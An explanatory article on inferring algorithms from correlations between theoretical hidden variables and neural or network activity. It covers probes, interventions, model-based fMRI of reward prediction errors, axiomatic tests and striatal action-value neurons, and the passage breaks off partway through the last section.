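# When does correlation with a model's hidden variables show that a network implements the algorithm?

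## The inference from matching activity to a shared algorithm

Neuroscientists and artificial intelligence researchers often explain a system's behaviour by naming an algorithm that it runs. Much of their evidence starts with a theory of the behaviour that includes a quantity that can't be observed directly, such as the reward an animal expects from pressing a lever. Researchers calculate what that quantity should be at each moment, then look for activity in the brain, or in an artificial neural network, that rises and falls with it. When they find some, they conclude that the system computes the quantity, and sometimes that it runs the theory's whole algorithm.

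Philosophers of mind have long debated whether matching activity shows that a system implements an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces one line of this debate to Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s. On that early view, a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the transitions agree. Critics replied that such mappings are far too easy to find, and later accounts added that causes and effects inside the system must match those inside the algorithm. The question is more pressing for artificial networks because researchers can record every unit and overwrite any value, so a weak inference is rarely due to the limits of their instruments.

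### Functions and algorithms

A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs. Addition, for example, pairs 47 and 38 with 85 but doesn't specify how to compute the sum. An algorithm is the series of steps that produces the output from the inputs. The vision scientist David Marr made this distinction famous in his book *Vision* (1982), using a cash register as an example. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes, lists his three levels: the theory of addition, with rules such as commutativity; the procedure of adding the least significant digits first and carrying; and the wires and transistors.

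Consider two adding machines. The carrying machine works as children do at school: 7 plus 8 is 15, so it writes 5 and keeps a carry of 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8. The counting machine has a wheel marked 0 to 9. It sets the wheel to 7, the last digit of 47, and advances it by 38 clicks, keeping a tally of how often the wheel passes from 9 back to 0. The wheel stops at 5 with a tally of 4, and the machine adds the tally to the 4 of 47. Both machines answer 85, and both get every other sum right, so their answers alone will never separate them. (Their speed might, since the counting machine takes longer when the second number is large.)

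The carry is a hidden (or latent) variable, meaning an internal quantity in a theory's computation that does not show in behaviour. Suppose an investigator believes that a sealed counting machine is a carrying machine, and tests it only on sums whose second number is in the thirties. The tally always equals the tens digit of the second number plus what the carry would be, so on these sums it is 3 when the carry would be 0 and 4 when the carry would be 1. The investigator therefore finds activity that tracks the carry perfectly, even though the machine never computes a carry.

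### From a theory to a regressor

In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) describe the standard procedure for people and animals. A researcher writes the theory as equations with a few free parameters and picks the values that best account for the subject's choices. The researcher then runs the fitted model through the same trials, usually feeding it the subject's actual choices so that both have the same history, and records the hidden variable's value on each trial. The resulting series is a regressor. For a language model, the series would have one value per token, the word or word fragment that the model reads as a unit.

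The last step compares the regressor with recorded activity. *Getting blood from a stone* (Halpern and Gureckis, 2026) describes the simplest version for brain recordings, in which the activity on each trial equals a constant, plus a slope times the hidden variable, plus noise. If the slope differs reliably from zero, researchers report that the activity tracks the variable. They call this method model-based imaging when the recordings are brain scans. For artificial networks, they can often skip the fitting because the input already determines what the value of the theory's variable should be.

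The inference can go wrong as early as the stage of fitting models to behaviour. Wilson and Collins recount a simulated case in which an artificial agent learned from reward, and two models were fitted to its choices. The first model repeated rewarded choices and abandoned unrewarded ones, while the second tended to repeat earlier choices and ignored reward. The second model fitted better because an agent that learns from reward also tends to repeat its choices. Hidden variables taken from that model would have belonged to an algorithm that cannot do the task. Wilson and Collins therefore advise researchers to simulate the fitted model and check that it reproduces the behaviour before interpreting anything inside it.

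### Values and prediction errors

The best-known hidden variables come from theories of reward learning. The simplest rule is

V(next) = V + α(r − V)

where V is the reward expected on this trial, r is the reward received, and V(next) is the expectation carried to the next trial. The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far each outcome moves the expectation. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error: positive when the outcome beats expectation, negative when it falls short.

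Bech, Crochet and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, point out that this rule amounts to a weighted average of past rewards, and that it misses some things animals do. An animal that knows a light predicts food can learn that a tone predicts the light, although no food follows the tone directly. Temporal difference (TD) learning handles such cases by splitting a trial into successive states, each with its own value. Its error is

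δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of the current state then moves by αδ. An error can now arise without any reward, when a state leads to another that is worth more than expected.

In this example, three trials have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the initial expectation is zero. In the TD version, each trial has a cue step without reward and then an outcome step, and the discount is 0.9.

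| Trial | Reward r | Expected reward V | Prediction error r − V | V(next) | TD error at the cue step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.375 | 0.45 |

In the cue column, the error on trial 2 is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, because the outcome step already has a value of 0.5. This error raises the cue's value to 0.225. On trial 3 the error is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225, which is again 0.45. No further state follows the outcome step, so the TD error there reduces to r − V and matches the fourth column exactly. A researcher who records activity only when rewards arrive therefore cannot tell the two learning rules apart.

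Over the three trials, the prediction error has a correlation of 0.96 with the reward itself. A brain region that responds only to reward, regardless of expectation, would therefore look very much like one that computes prediction errors. Comparing trials 1 and 2 would best distinguish them, because the reward stays at 1 while the expectation changes.

When a subject can choose, theories often give each option an action value, or Q-value, which is the reward expected from taking a given action in a given state. The same rule updates it, with Q in place of V, and in tasks of several steps the target includes the discounted value of the best next action. Wilson and Collins turn these values into choices with the softmax rule, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(βQ) and β sets how strictly choices follow value. With values of 0.375 and 0.175 and a β of 5, the better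 option has a probability of about 0.73. But a learner could also acquire that probability directly, by strengthening its tendency to repeat rewarded actions, without estimating the value of either option. Such a learner has a policy, which gives a probability for each action, but no action values, and its choices may look the same as those of a learner that has them.

### Four claims of rising strength

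"The network represents the prediction error" can mean four different things. A quantity is decodable if the activity contains information about it. It is specific if the activity carries this quantity and not merely a correlated one. It is used if later computation depends on it. The algorithm is implemented if the system produces and uses the quantity by the algorithm's steps. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions for mechanistic interpretability, the study of computations inside artificial networks, and argue that neuroscientists had to learn them first.

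To show that a quantity is decodable, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts the quantity from a network's activations (the values its units take on a given input). A probe's success shows rather little about what the network itself computes. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) describes a problem neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A sufficiently powerful decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, since all the visual system's information about a scene passes through the retina, but the decoder would be recognising the objects, not the retina. For this reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend simple probes, along with a control task in which the probe learns random labels. If the probe does almost as well on those, its accuracy reflects its own capacity to fit patterns.

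But a control task does not establish specificity. Random labels have no systematic relation to anything, whereas the alternatives that could mislead us are quantities correlated with the one of interest, as reward is with prediction error. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech that picks up word frequency instead. Telling them apart requires finding or building inputs on which the candidate quantities differ. For the sealed adding machine, those inputs are sums whose second number lies outside the thirties.

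Even when a signal is specific, the network may not use it. Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many visual areas, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. Testing whether a network uses a signal requires an intervention. In an ablation, researchers set part of the network's activity to zero or to an uninformative value and observe what changes. In steering, they push activity to a chosen value and see whether behaviour changes as the theory predicts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that no amount of correlational evidence can replace such tests. If activity at some layer predicts when a model will refuse a request, that supports the claim that refusal is decodable there, but it does not show that the layer computes refusal,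 because an earlier layer might drive both the activity and the refusal.

Interventions can also mislead. An ablation may change nothing because a redundant copy of the information kept the behaviour going, as Barez and colleagues warn. If the behaviour does change, the ablation may have disturbed other parts of the system. Hu and colleagues give an example from the zebra finch. Suddenly silencing one song region disrupts the bird's singing at once because it upsets circuits downstream, whereas permanent damage to the same region causes only a temporary deficit.

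An effect on behaviour shows that a component matters, but not what it does. Suppose the investigator of the counting machine steers the tally from 4 to 3 during the sum 47 + 38. The answer drops from 85 to 75, as it would if a carry had gone from 1 to 0. The test confirms that the machine uses the tally, but it also seems to confirm the wrong algorithm, carrying. An ablation is more revealing if the investigator looks at the actual answers and not just at whether they got worse. With its carry set to zero, a carrying machine would answer 75 to 47 + 38 and still get 42 + 31 right, whereas the counting machine with its tally set to zero answers 45 and 43.

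An interchange intervention tests the algorithm more directly. Researchers replace part of the network's activity on one input with the same part's activity on another input, then check whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction for the same swap. For example, an investigator can run 12 + 61, which needs no carry, and copy the supposed carry from that run into 47 + 38. The carrying algorithm predicts 75. The counting machine receives a tally of 6, adds it to the 4 in 47, and outputs 105. A swap from 42 + 31 would not reveal the difference, because the tally there is 3 and both algorithms give 75.

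Such a swap mostly tests what happens downstream of the copied activity. Implementation also depends on how the quantity is produced, so researchers need to change the inputs to the supposed carry as well and check that it responds only to the last digits. Geiger and colleagues state the general requirement precisely in their theory of causal abstraction: a system implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects under some suitable translation between them. How much this definition rules out depends on how much freedom the translation has, and it is hard to decide how much to allow.

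### What a correlation is worth when rivals predict it too

Probabilities offer a simple way to express the weakness of correlational evidence. Suppose that before an experiment, a researcher gives a theory a probability of 0.30 and its rivals the remaining 0.70. If the theory is true, the probability of finding the correlation is 0.95. The experiment finds the correlation. How confident should the researcher now be in the theory?

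That depends on the rivals. If they give the correlation a probability of 0.80 on average, Bayes' rule yields

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 0.34

and the experiment has barely moved the theory. If the rivals give the correlation only 0.05, the second product in the denominator falls to 0.035 and the theory rises to about 0.89. The theory predicted the same thing with the same confidence in both cases. What counts is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under the theory divided by its probability under the rivals, which is about 1.2 in one case and 19 in the other.

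Repeating the experiment guards against flukes, but it may not help to separate the theory from its rivals. Suppose the average of 0.80 arises because most of the rivals, with 84 per cent of the rivals' combined probability, predict the correlation as firmly as the theory does, while the rest rule it out. The first positive result eliminates the rest. Every later replication is then equally likely under the theory and under the surviving rivals, so the theory's probability stays at 0.34 however many laboratories confirm the finding.

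The same reversal affects the choice of a theory from behaviour. Wilson and Collins simulated choices between two slot machines using five models, then checked which model best fitted each set of choices. When the random-choice model had produced the data, it always fitted best. Yet in the noisier of their two simulations, when the random model fitted best, there was only a 54 per cent chance that it had produced the data, because data from the other models often looked random too. The most complex model fitted its own data best only 30 per cent of the time, but when it fitted any data set best, there was a 97 per cent chance that it had produced that set. These percentages assume that the five models were equally likely beforehand and that one of them produced the data. In real studies, the true source may be a model that nobody thought of, and comparing the favoured theory only with weak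 rivals makes it look better than it is.

The rival explanations should always include the possibility that the system runs no relevant algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations while scanning its brain. Analyses that were standard at the time identified regions predictive of social emotions. Probes, and even some causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. An untrained network of the same design is therefore a useful comparison. If a probe also finds the theory's variable there, the likelihood ratio between the theory and this rival is close to 1.

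Interventions, too, can distinguish between two algorithms only when the algorithms predict different results. Copying the tally from 42 + 31 is a causal experiment, but it doesn't distinguish the carrying algorithm from the counting algorithm any better than the correlation did, because both predict 75. Copying it from 12 + 61 does distinguish them, but the investigator would only think to try that sum after writing down what a counting machine would do.

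## Reward prediction errors in brain scans

Much of the evidence that human brains compute reward prediction errors comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner measures neural activity indirectly, through the oxygen level of the blood, which changes as nearby neurons become more or less active. It takes these measurements in blocks of tissue called voxels, typically about 3 millimetres on each side, and can follow changes over about two seconds.

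In a model-based fMRI study of reward learning, the researchers fit the learning rate to the subject's choices and compute a prediction error for each trial. To predict the scan, they represent each error as a brief pulse at the moment the reward appeared, with a height equal to the error, and spread the pulse over several seconds to imitate the slow rise and fall of blood oxygen. They then regress the recorded signal in each voxel on this predicted signal, and map the voxels where the slope differs reliably from zero across subjects.

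*Neuroeconomics Lecture 1*, by the economist Mark Dean, describes an early study from 2003 in which O'Doherty and colleagues scanned thirsty people's brains while showing them unfamiliar symbols that signalled either a tasty or a neutral drink. They computed prediction errors with temporal difference learning and found that activity in the ventral striatum rose and fell with them. The ventral striatum lies deep in the brain and receives many connections from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. In monkeys, these neurons fire when a reward is unexpected and pause when an expected reward fails to arrive, so the human result seemed to agree with the animal findings. But it depended on assumptions about how much each person valued the tasty drink, how they learned, and how fast.

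### How much a wrong regressor matters

Researchers often can't estimate the learning rate precisely, because a subject makes too few choices or, in some experiments, none at all. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, worked out what happens to the brain results when the rate is wrong. Suppose that activity in a region really does follow the series of prediction errors produced by the subject's true learning rate. The recorded activity is then

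y = β × x(true) + noise

where β is the true size of the effect. The researcher has a different series, x(fit), from a fitted learning rate. To keep the algebra simple, shift and scale both series so that each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary least squares estimates the slope by multiplying x(fit) by y on each trial, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squares of x(fit). Substituting for y gives

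estimated effect = β × Σ[x(fit) × x(true)] / Σ[x(fit)²] + Σ[x(fit) × noise] / Σ[x(fit)²]

The noise has no relation to the regressor, so the last term is zero on average. Over T trials, the sum of squares equals T, and the sum of the products of the two series equals T times their correlation, ρ. What remains is

estimated effect = β × ρ

If the two series correlate at 0.8, the researcher recovers four-fifths of the true effect. The derivation holds even if the series come from different theories, so if a region responds only to reward, the same equation gives the effect that the researcher will find there with a prediction-error regressor.

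How large is ρ in practice? For rewards drawn from a distribution that stays the same throughout a long experiment, Wilson and Niv derived exact formulas. With a true learning rate a and a fitted one b, they are

ρ(values) = √[ab(2 − a)(2 − b)] / (a + b − ab)

ρ(prediction errors) = (a + b) × √[(2 − a)(2 − b)] / [2(a + b − ab)]

If a subject's true learning rate is 0.1, their expectations change slowly. At a fitted rate of 0.9, the last reward almost completely replaces the previous expectation. Yet the expected rewards computed with these two rates correlate at about 0.48, and the prediction errors at about 0.79.

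Prediction errors computed with different learning rates correlate strongly because both subtract an expectation from the same reward. When rewards are independent from trial to trial, the current reward is unrelated to the expectation, so the two error series share all the variation that comes from the reward and differ only in the part that comes from the expectation. That part is largest when the learning rate is 1, because the expectation is then the previous reward and varies as much as reward does. The lowest possible correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71, between errors computed with a learning rate of 1 and errors computed with a rate close to zero.

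A learner with a learning rate of zero never changes its expectation, so its prediction error is the reward minus a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation, so this prediction error correlates perfectly with reward. For a learning rate of α, the correlation between reward and prediction error is √(1 − α/2), which is 0.97 when α is 0.1 and 0.87 when α is 0.5. A region that responds only to reward will therefore appear to encode prediction errors in almost any experiment of this design.

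Statistical tests do little to prevent this. The t statistic, which compares an estimated effect with its uncertainty, depends on ρ, the number of trials, and the ratio of the signal's strength to the noise:

t = ρ × ratio × √(T − 2) / √[1 + ratio² × (1 − ρ²)]

With 50 trials and a ratio of 1, which Wilson and Niv call fairly typical, a perfect regressor gives a t of 6.9. For prediction errors, fitting a learning rate of 0.9 when the truth is 0.1 gives 4.7, and the worst possible mismatch gives 4.0. All of these are significant at the 0.001 level, so finding a "significant prediction error" in one subject gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between prediction error and reward. Stronger signals make it easier to tell regressors apart. At a ratio of 11, the same mismatch between 0.1 and 0.9 cuts t from 76 to 9. But a researcher who tried only the wrong regressor would still see an overwhelming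 effect and have no reason to doubt it.

### Two reanalysed experiments

Wilson and Niv tested the theory on two published datasets, each with 16 subjects, by repeating the analysis with learning rates from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01. In one, subjects chose among five symbols, each with a fixed distribution of rewards. One symbol paid either nothing or 40 cents with equal probability, and it was the one of interest because subjects had already learned what the others paid. In the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, the estimated effects barely changed across the whole range of learning rates. For most subjects, the best rate made the scans at most about seven times as probable as the worst rate did (a log likelihood difference of less than 2).

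The other experiment gave each subject two blocks of 150 choices among four options whose average payouts drifted over time. Drift changes the mathematics because neighbouring trials now have similar rewards. An expectation based on the last reward resembles one based on the last ten, so here the values are fairly insensitive to the learning rate and the prediction errors are more sensitive, the reverse of the case with fixed rewards. (Slow drift can also create correlations between unrelated series, a problem that has troubled studies of action values.)

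In this second dataset, Wilson and Niv examined a region of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The region's activity correlated significantly with prediction errors when the model's learning rate was low and with values when it was high. A researcher could therefore have concluded that the region represented either one, depending on the learning rate they chose.

The likely explanation is that the region's activity follows the size of the reward. When rewards drift, a slow learner's expectation hardly changes, so its prediction errors rise and fall with the rewards. A fast learner's values also rise and fall with the rewards, because its expectation keeps up with the drift. Other studies had already linked the region to reward size. The signal in this region was about 11 times as strong as the noise, compared with 0.4 times in the accumbens data, and an average learning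 rate of 0.36 fit the scans best. But that rate is only the best within the model, and a region that follows reward size would also have a best-fitting rate.

According to Wilson and Niv, these results imply that a poor estimate of the learning rate will rarely prevent researchers from finding where reward learning happens, but also that it is hard to determine which quantity the region computes.

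### When the learning rate does matter

Studies that compare groups of people, such as patients with depression and healthy volunteers, are an important exception to this good news. Katahira and Toyama (2021) considered these studies in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*. Several had reported weaker responses to prediction errors in depression, and several had used one learning rate for everybody because individual estimates are noisy.

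Katahira and Toyama simulated 20 patients with a true learning rate of 0.2 and 20 healthy people with a true rate of 0.4. They gave both groups the same neural response to prediction errors, with an effect of 1, and then analysed everyone with a shared learning rate of 0.3. Under their formulas, the average estimated effect is 0.97 for the patients and 1.03 for the healthy group. These distortions are tiny, but because they go in opposite directions, the simulated experiment found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.039). The formulas imply that about half of all experiments of this size would find one. Researchers reporting this result would conclude that depression blunts the brain's response to prediction errors, even though the patients' brains responded normally and the patients only learned more slowly.

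More trials make the false difference easier to detect. Fitting the model to each subject separately removes much of the bias, but only if the model has the right components. In another simulation, the groups differed in how quickly they forgot the values of options they had not chosen. A model without forgetting produced a false difference in prediction errors even when fitted to each subject, while a model with forgetting did not.

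These simulations show that an artefact can arise, but not how often it has. Katahira and Toyama cite a study of unmedicated depression by Kumar and colleagues, in which the difference between groups stayed about the same size when learning rates were fitted individually. A wrong learning rate can't be the whole explanation for that difference, though the model's omission of forgetting might still be.

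### Separating prediction error from reward

One remedy is to split the prediction error into its parts. A region that computes r − V should respond positively to reward and negatively to expected reward. The researcher therefore fits

activity = constant + b₁ × r + b₂ × (−V) + noise

and requires both b₁ and b₂ to be reliably positive. A region that follows only reward has a b₂ of zero, and will fail however closely its activity correlates with the prediction error.

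Some studies enter reward and prediction error together instead. Katahira and Toyama show that this is the same test with the terms rearranged. Since b × (r − V) equals b × r plus b × (−V), the coefficient on prediction error is the coefficient on negative expectation. The coefficient on reward becomes harder to interpret, and its estimate is noisier because the two regressors are strongly correlated.

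Splitting the signal into reward and expectation requires more data than detecting the whole signal. With fixed rewards and a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation's standard deviation is only about 23 per cent of the reward's, and all the evidence that distinguishes prediction error from reward has to come from that small variation. Splitting also makes group comparisons less reliable. In the depression simulation, the estimated effect of negative expectation averaged 0.77 in patients and 1.17 in healthy people, and splitting raised the chance of finding a false difference between the groups from about 50 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Splitting is the best safeguard against mistaking reward for prediction error, but it also depends most on an accurate learning rate.

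Researchers can also compare how well the two regressors explain the activity. Erdeniz, Rohe and colleagues (2013), in *A simple solution for model comparison in bold imaging*, simulated one brain region whose signal was 80 per cent reward and 20 per cent prediction error, and another with the proportions reversed. The reward and prediction-error series correlated at 0.89. When tested against zero, both regressors were significant in both regions, so researchers who used only one of them would have attributed the same function to both regions. Comparing how much activity each regressor left unexplained correctly identified the dominant signal in each region.

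Rohe and colleagues applied this comparison to real scans. When tested against zero, reward and prediction error each correlated with activity in the striatum, the midbrain and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. When the two were compared directly, prediction error better explained activity in the striatum and midbrain, while reward better explained activity in the orbitofrontal region. This is much stronger evidence than a map made with prediction errors alone. However, the comparison only shows which of two candidates fits better, and in the simulation the losing signal still made up a fifth of the activity.

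Simulating competing algorithms shows whether a planned experiment can distinguish them. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, argue that even when one model fits behaviour better, researchers should reject a competitor only after simulating it and showing that it fails to produce the behaviour in question. The same approach works for scans. Researchers can run each candidate algorithm on the planned trials, generate artificial brain data from it, and check whether the analysis identifies the algorithm that produced the data. If it doesn't, they can change the reward schedule before testing anyone.

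### A case in which brain data separated the rivals

One such comparison is between two theories of how people learn categories. According to exemplar theory, people remember individual members of a category and compare each new object with all of them. According to prototype theory, they store a summary of the typical member and compare new objects with that. Suppose someone has learned that a penguin is a bird. Under exemplar theory, a penguin matches the bird category well because the person remembers penguins. Under prototype theory, it matches poorly because it is far from the average bird. Both theories may still predict that the person will answer "bird", and psychologists had argued for over thirty years without settling the matter from behaviour.

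Mack, Preston and Love (2013), in *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, taught 20 people to sort nine objects into two categories. The participants then sorted those objects and seven new ones in the scanner, without being told whether they were right. The researchers fitted both theories to each person's behaviour during learning, and the fitted models predicted the choices in the scanner about equally well. The difference between the models' predictions was reliable for only one of the 20 people.

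The hidden variable was representational match, Mack and colleagues' term for the total similarity between an object and everything a model has stored about the categories. The two models compute it with the same formula but from different memories, so its values differ on the same trials even when the models predict identical choices. Mack and colleagues trained a decoder for each model to predict the match from patterns of activity across the whole brain, then measured how much information the decoder's predictions shared with the model's values on scans left out of the training. The exemplar model's values shared more information with the decoder's predictions than the prototype model's did, and the average correlations were 0.67 and 0.46. The scans favoured the exemplar model for 13 people and the prototype model for one, and could not distinguish the models for six.

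The exemplar model might have matched the brain data better only because it is more complex. To test this, Mack and colleagues generated artificial brain data from the exemplar model and from the prototype model, with the signal in only 5 per cent of 5,000 simulated voxels. The analysis correctly identified whichever model had produced the data, so a tendency to favour complex models doesn't explain the result.

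The decoder's results are not conclusive, because once learning has stopped, the representational match depends only on which object is on the screen. A decoder might therefore calculate the match from activity that represents the object's appearance, much as a powerful enough decoder could recognise objects from activity in the retina. Mack and colleagues partly answer this objection. In exemplar theory, people also give more weight to the features that matter for the category. In regions beyond the early visual areas, the similarity between activity patterns followed these weighted features, while similarity in physical appearance accounted for patterns only in the primary visual cortex. This suggests that the brain had reorganised its representations of the objects for the task, as exemplar theory predicts, though a prototype model can weight features too.

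Mack and colleagues found that the prototype model also explained some of the activity, and they caution that their result holds for one task, one set of categories and the models they compared. The result is still an advance on the behavioural evidence because the two theories predicted different values for the hidden variable, whereas reward and prediction error have similar values on most trials.

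### Testing every prediction-error model at once

The remedies so far all require the researcher to assume a particular version of the theory, including how much a subject values five dollars, how expectations form, and what the learning rate is. If the test fails, any of these assumptions could be the reason. *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* (Rutledge, Dean and colleagues, 2010) avoids them by using a method from economics that tests all versions of a theory together.

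Economists use the method to test the theory that people choose whatever has the highest utility, even though nobody can observe utility. Suppose someone picks Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat, a Kit Kat over crisps, and crisps over Jaffa Cakes. Dean (2010) explains in *Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience* that no set of utilities could produce these choices. The whole theory therefore fails for this person, without anyone having to guess the utility of each snack.

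The equivalent for prediction errors starts with a table of brain responses. Let A(z, p) be the activity in a region when a person receives prize z from lottery p. The region encodes a prediction error, in the broadest sense, if there are numbers for the experienced reward of each prize and the predicted reward of each lottery such that A goes up with the experienced reward and down with the predicted one. The activity must also be the same whenever the two are equal, and the predicted reward of a lottery that always pays z must equal the experienced reward of z. The definition allows any values for the rewards and any beliefs about the lotteries. It doesn't even require subtraction, and a difference of logarithms would do. Dean states three axioms that such a region has to satisfy:

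- If one prize produces more activity than another when both come from the same lottery, it does so for every lottery that can pay both. In symbols, if A(z, p) > A(w, p), then A(z, q) > A(w, q).
- If a prize produces more activity when it comes from one lottery than from another, every other prize that both lotteries can pay does too. In symbols, if A(z, p) > A(z, q), then A(w, p) > A(w, q).
- Prizes that a person was certain to receive all produce the same activity. In symbols, A(z, certain z) = A(w, certain w).

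Each axiom follows from the definition. The first holds because the better prize gives more reward whichever lottery it comes from, and the second because any prize produces a larger prediction error when the predicted reward is lower. The third holds because there is no error when the outcome was certain. With only two prizes, the converse is also true. If a region satisfies all three axioms, its activity is a prediction error for some set of rewards and predictions. With more prizes, the axioms are still necessary but no longer sufficient.

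The experiment therefore used two prizes, winning 5 dollars and losing 5 dollars, and five lotteries, with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent chance of winning. Fourteen people took part, and the researchers excluded two who moved too much in the scanner. On each trial a person chose between one of the five lotteries and a decoy, and then saw the outcome. The two certain lotteries have one possible outcome each and the other three have two, which makes eight combinations of prize and lottery. In the analysis that Dean presents, the researchers pooled everyone's data as if they came from a single person and estimated the region's response to each combination.

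The table illustrates how the axioms separate rival theories by showing what three simple signals would look like. In it, each prize's reward is its face value, and the expected reward is the average payout.

| Outcome | Prediction error | Reward | Surprise (size of the error, ignoring its sign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, 25% chance of winning | 7.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Lose, 25% chance of winning | −2.5 | −5 | 2.5 |
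| Win, 75% chance of winning | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Lose, 75% chance of winning | −7.5 | −5 | 7.5 |
| Certain win | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Certain loss | 0 | −5 | 0 |

A region that responds to reward breaks the third axiom, because a certain win produces more activity than a certain loss. So this design distinguishes a reward response from a prediction error, which is very hard to do by correlation. A region that responds to surprise satisfies the third axiom but breaks the first, because winning produces more activity than losing when a win was unlikely, and less when it was likely. It also breaks the second axiom, because raising the chance of winning makes a win less surprising and a loss more surprising.

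Rutledge and colleagues found that activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms. Activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, did not. No choice of rewards, beliefs or learning rate could make its activity a prediction error, so they could reject the theory for that region. Further analysis suggested that the insula might respond to an outcome's salience, or how much it stands out, whether good or bad. In *Anterior insula reflects surprise in value-based decision-making and perception*, Loued-Khenissi, Pfeuffer and colleagues (2020) later linked the region to surprise in both perception and decisions about value. Testing only whether insula activity correlated with some version of the prediction error might have produced what looked like further support for the theory, particularly in an experiment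 where the most surprising outcomes were wins.

### What a region can pass without computing

Passing the axioms is weaker evidence than failing them. The third axiom requires two responses to be equal, and researchers accept it when they can't detect a difference, which is more likely when the data are noisy. A pass is therefore convincing only if there were enough data to reveal a violation. The insula's failure shows that the experiment could detect violations.

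Passing the test also doesn't identify an algorithm. Dean gives a parallel from the theory of choice. Someone who looks through the options in a fixed order and takes the first one that is good enough satisfies the same axiom as someone who picks the option with the highest utility. These are different algorithms, but no amount of choice data can distinguish them. Similarly, a region can satisfy the axioms for prediction errors whether expectations come from a running average of rewards, temporal difference learning, or calculating the odds. The test treats the response to each prize and lottery as fixed and doesn't track how anyone learned what to expect. It also doesn't show that the brain uses the signal to learn, and researchers have to manipulate dopamine to show that.

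Dean says the numbers recovered from scans of the nucleus accumbens looked sensible, but he leaves open whether they are "rewards" and "beliefs" in the ordinary sense. He suggests checking whether they also predict behaviour.

A more basic difficulty is that each voxel contains many neurons. Suppose that half of the active neurons in a region respond to reward and the other half respond less when the person expects more reward. Neither group satisfies the axioms, because each responds differently to a guaranteed win and a guaranteed loss. Their sum is r − V, which satisfies all three axioms, although no neuron in the region computes a prediction error. When Dean and his co-authors examined the timing of activity in the accumbens, they found signs that the overall response might similarly combine two signals that differ in delay and strength.

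Recordings with better timing can test that possibility. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues, 2012) applied the axioms to the brain's magnetic fields, which change within milliseconds, to find when a prediction-error signal appears during gambling. Discover magazine describes a more direct test by Max-Philipp Stenner and colleagues, who recorded from electrodes implanted in the nucleus accumbens of six people with epilepsy. They measured local field potentials, the combined electrical activity of neurons around the electrode, and found no unified reward prediction error. Six patients are a small sample. Field potentials and blood oxygen also reflect different aspects of neural activity, so the electrode and scan findings could both be correct. If they are, the scans detect a prediction error in the accumbens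 because they add together signals that are separate in its neurons.

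## Action values in the striatum

Electrodes can record one neuron at a time, which avoids the mixing of signals that makes brain scans hard to interpret. Researchers have used them to look for action values in both the ventral and dorsal striatum. Several groups reported that between 10 and 40 per cent of striatal neurons, depending on the significance threshold, encode the value of one particular action, and the finding became widely accepted. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) argued that the evidence did not support this conclusion, because the published methods would have produced the same findings whether or not the striatum contained action values. They left open whether it does.

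### The standard test

In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, such as going left or right, and each action pays off with some probability. The probabilities stay fixed for a block of trials and then change. The researcher fits a Q-learning model to the choices and regresses the neuron's spike count (the number of impulses it fired in a short window) on the model's two action values:

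s(t) = b₀ + b₁Q₁(t) + b₂Q₂(t) + noise

A coefficient counts as significant if its t statistic is above 2 or below −2, which is about the 5 per cent level. Researchers class a neuron as an action-value neuron if exactly one coefficient is significant. If both are significant with the same sign, they say the neuron encodes state value, or how good the situation is overall. If the signs are opposite, they say it encodes policy, because the animal's preference depends on the difference between the two values. A neuron unrelated to the task should count as an action-value neuron 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent of the time.

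Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein first tried the test on simulated neurons that encoded action values. A simulated Q-learner completed four blocks in an average of 174 trials, and each neuron's firing rate followed one of the learner's two action values. Because spiking is noisy, only 42 per cent of the neurons passed. The published figures of 10 to 40 per cent are therefore about what one would expect if a large share of striatal neurons encoded action values.

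### Why slow drift looks like value

They then simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk, starting at 2.5 impulses per second and changing on every trial by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. When they paired these neurons with action values from the learning simulation, 42 per cent passed, the same proportion as for the genuine action-value neurons, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations was 1.

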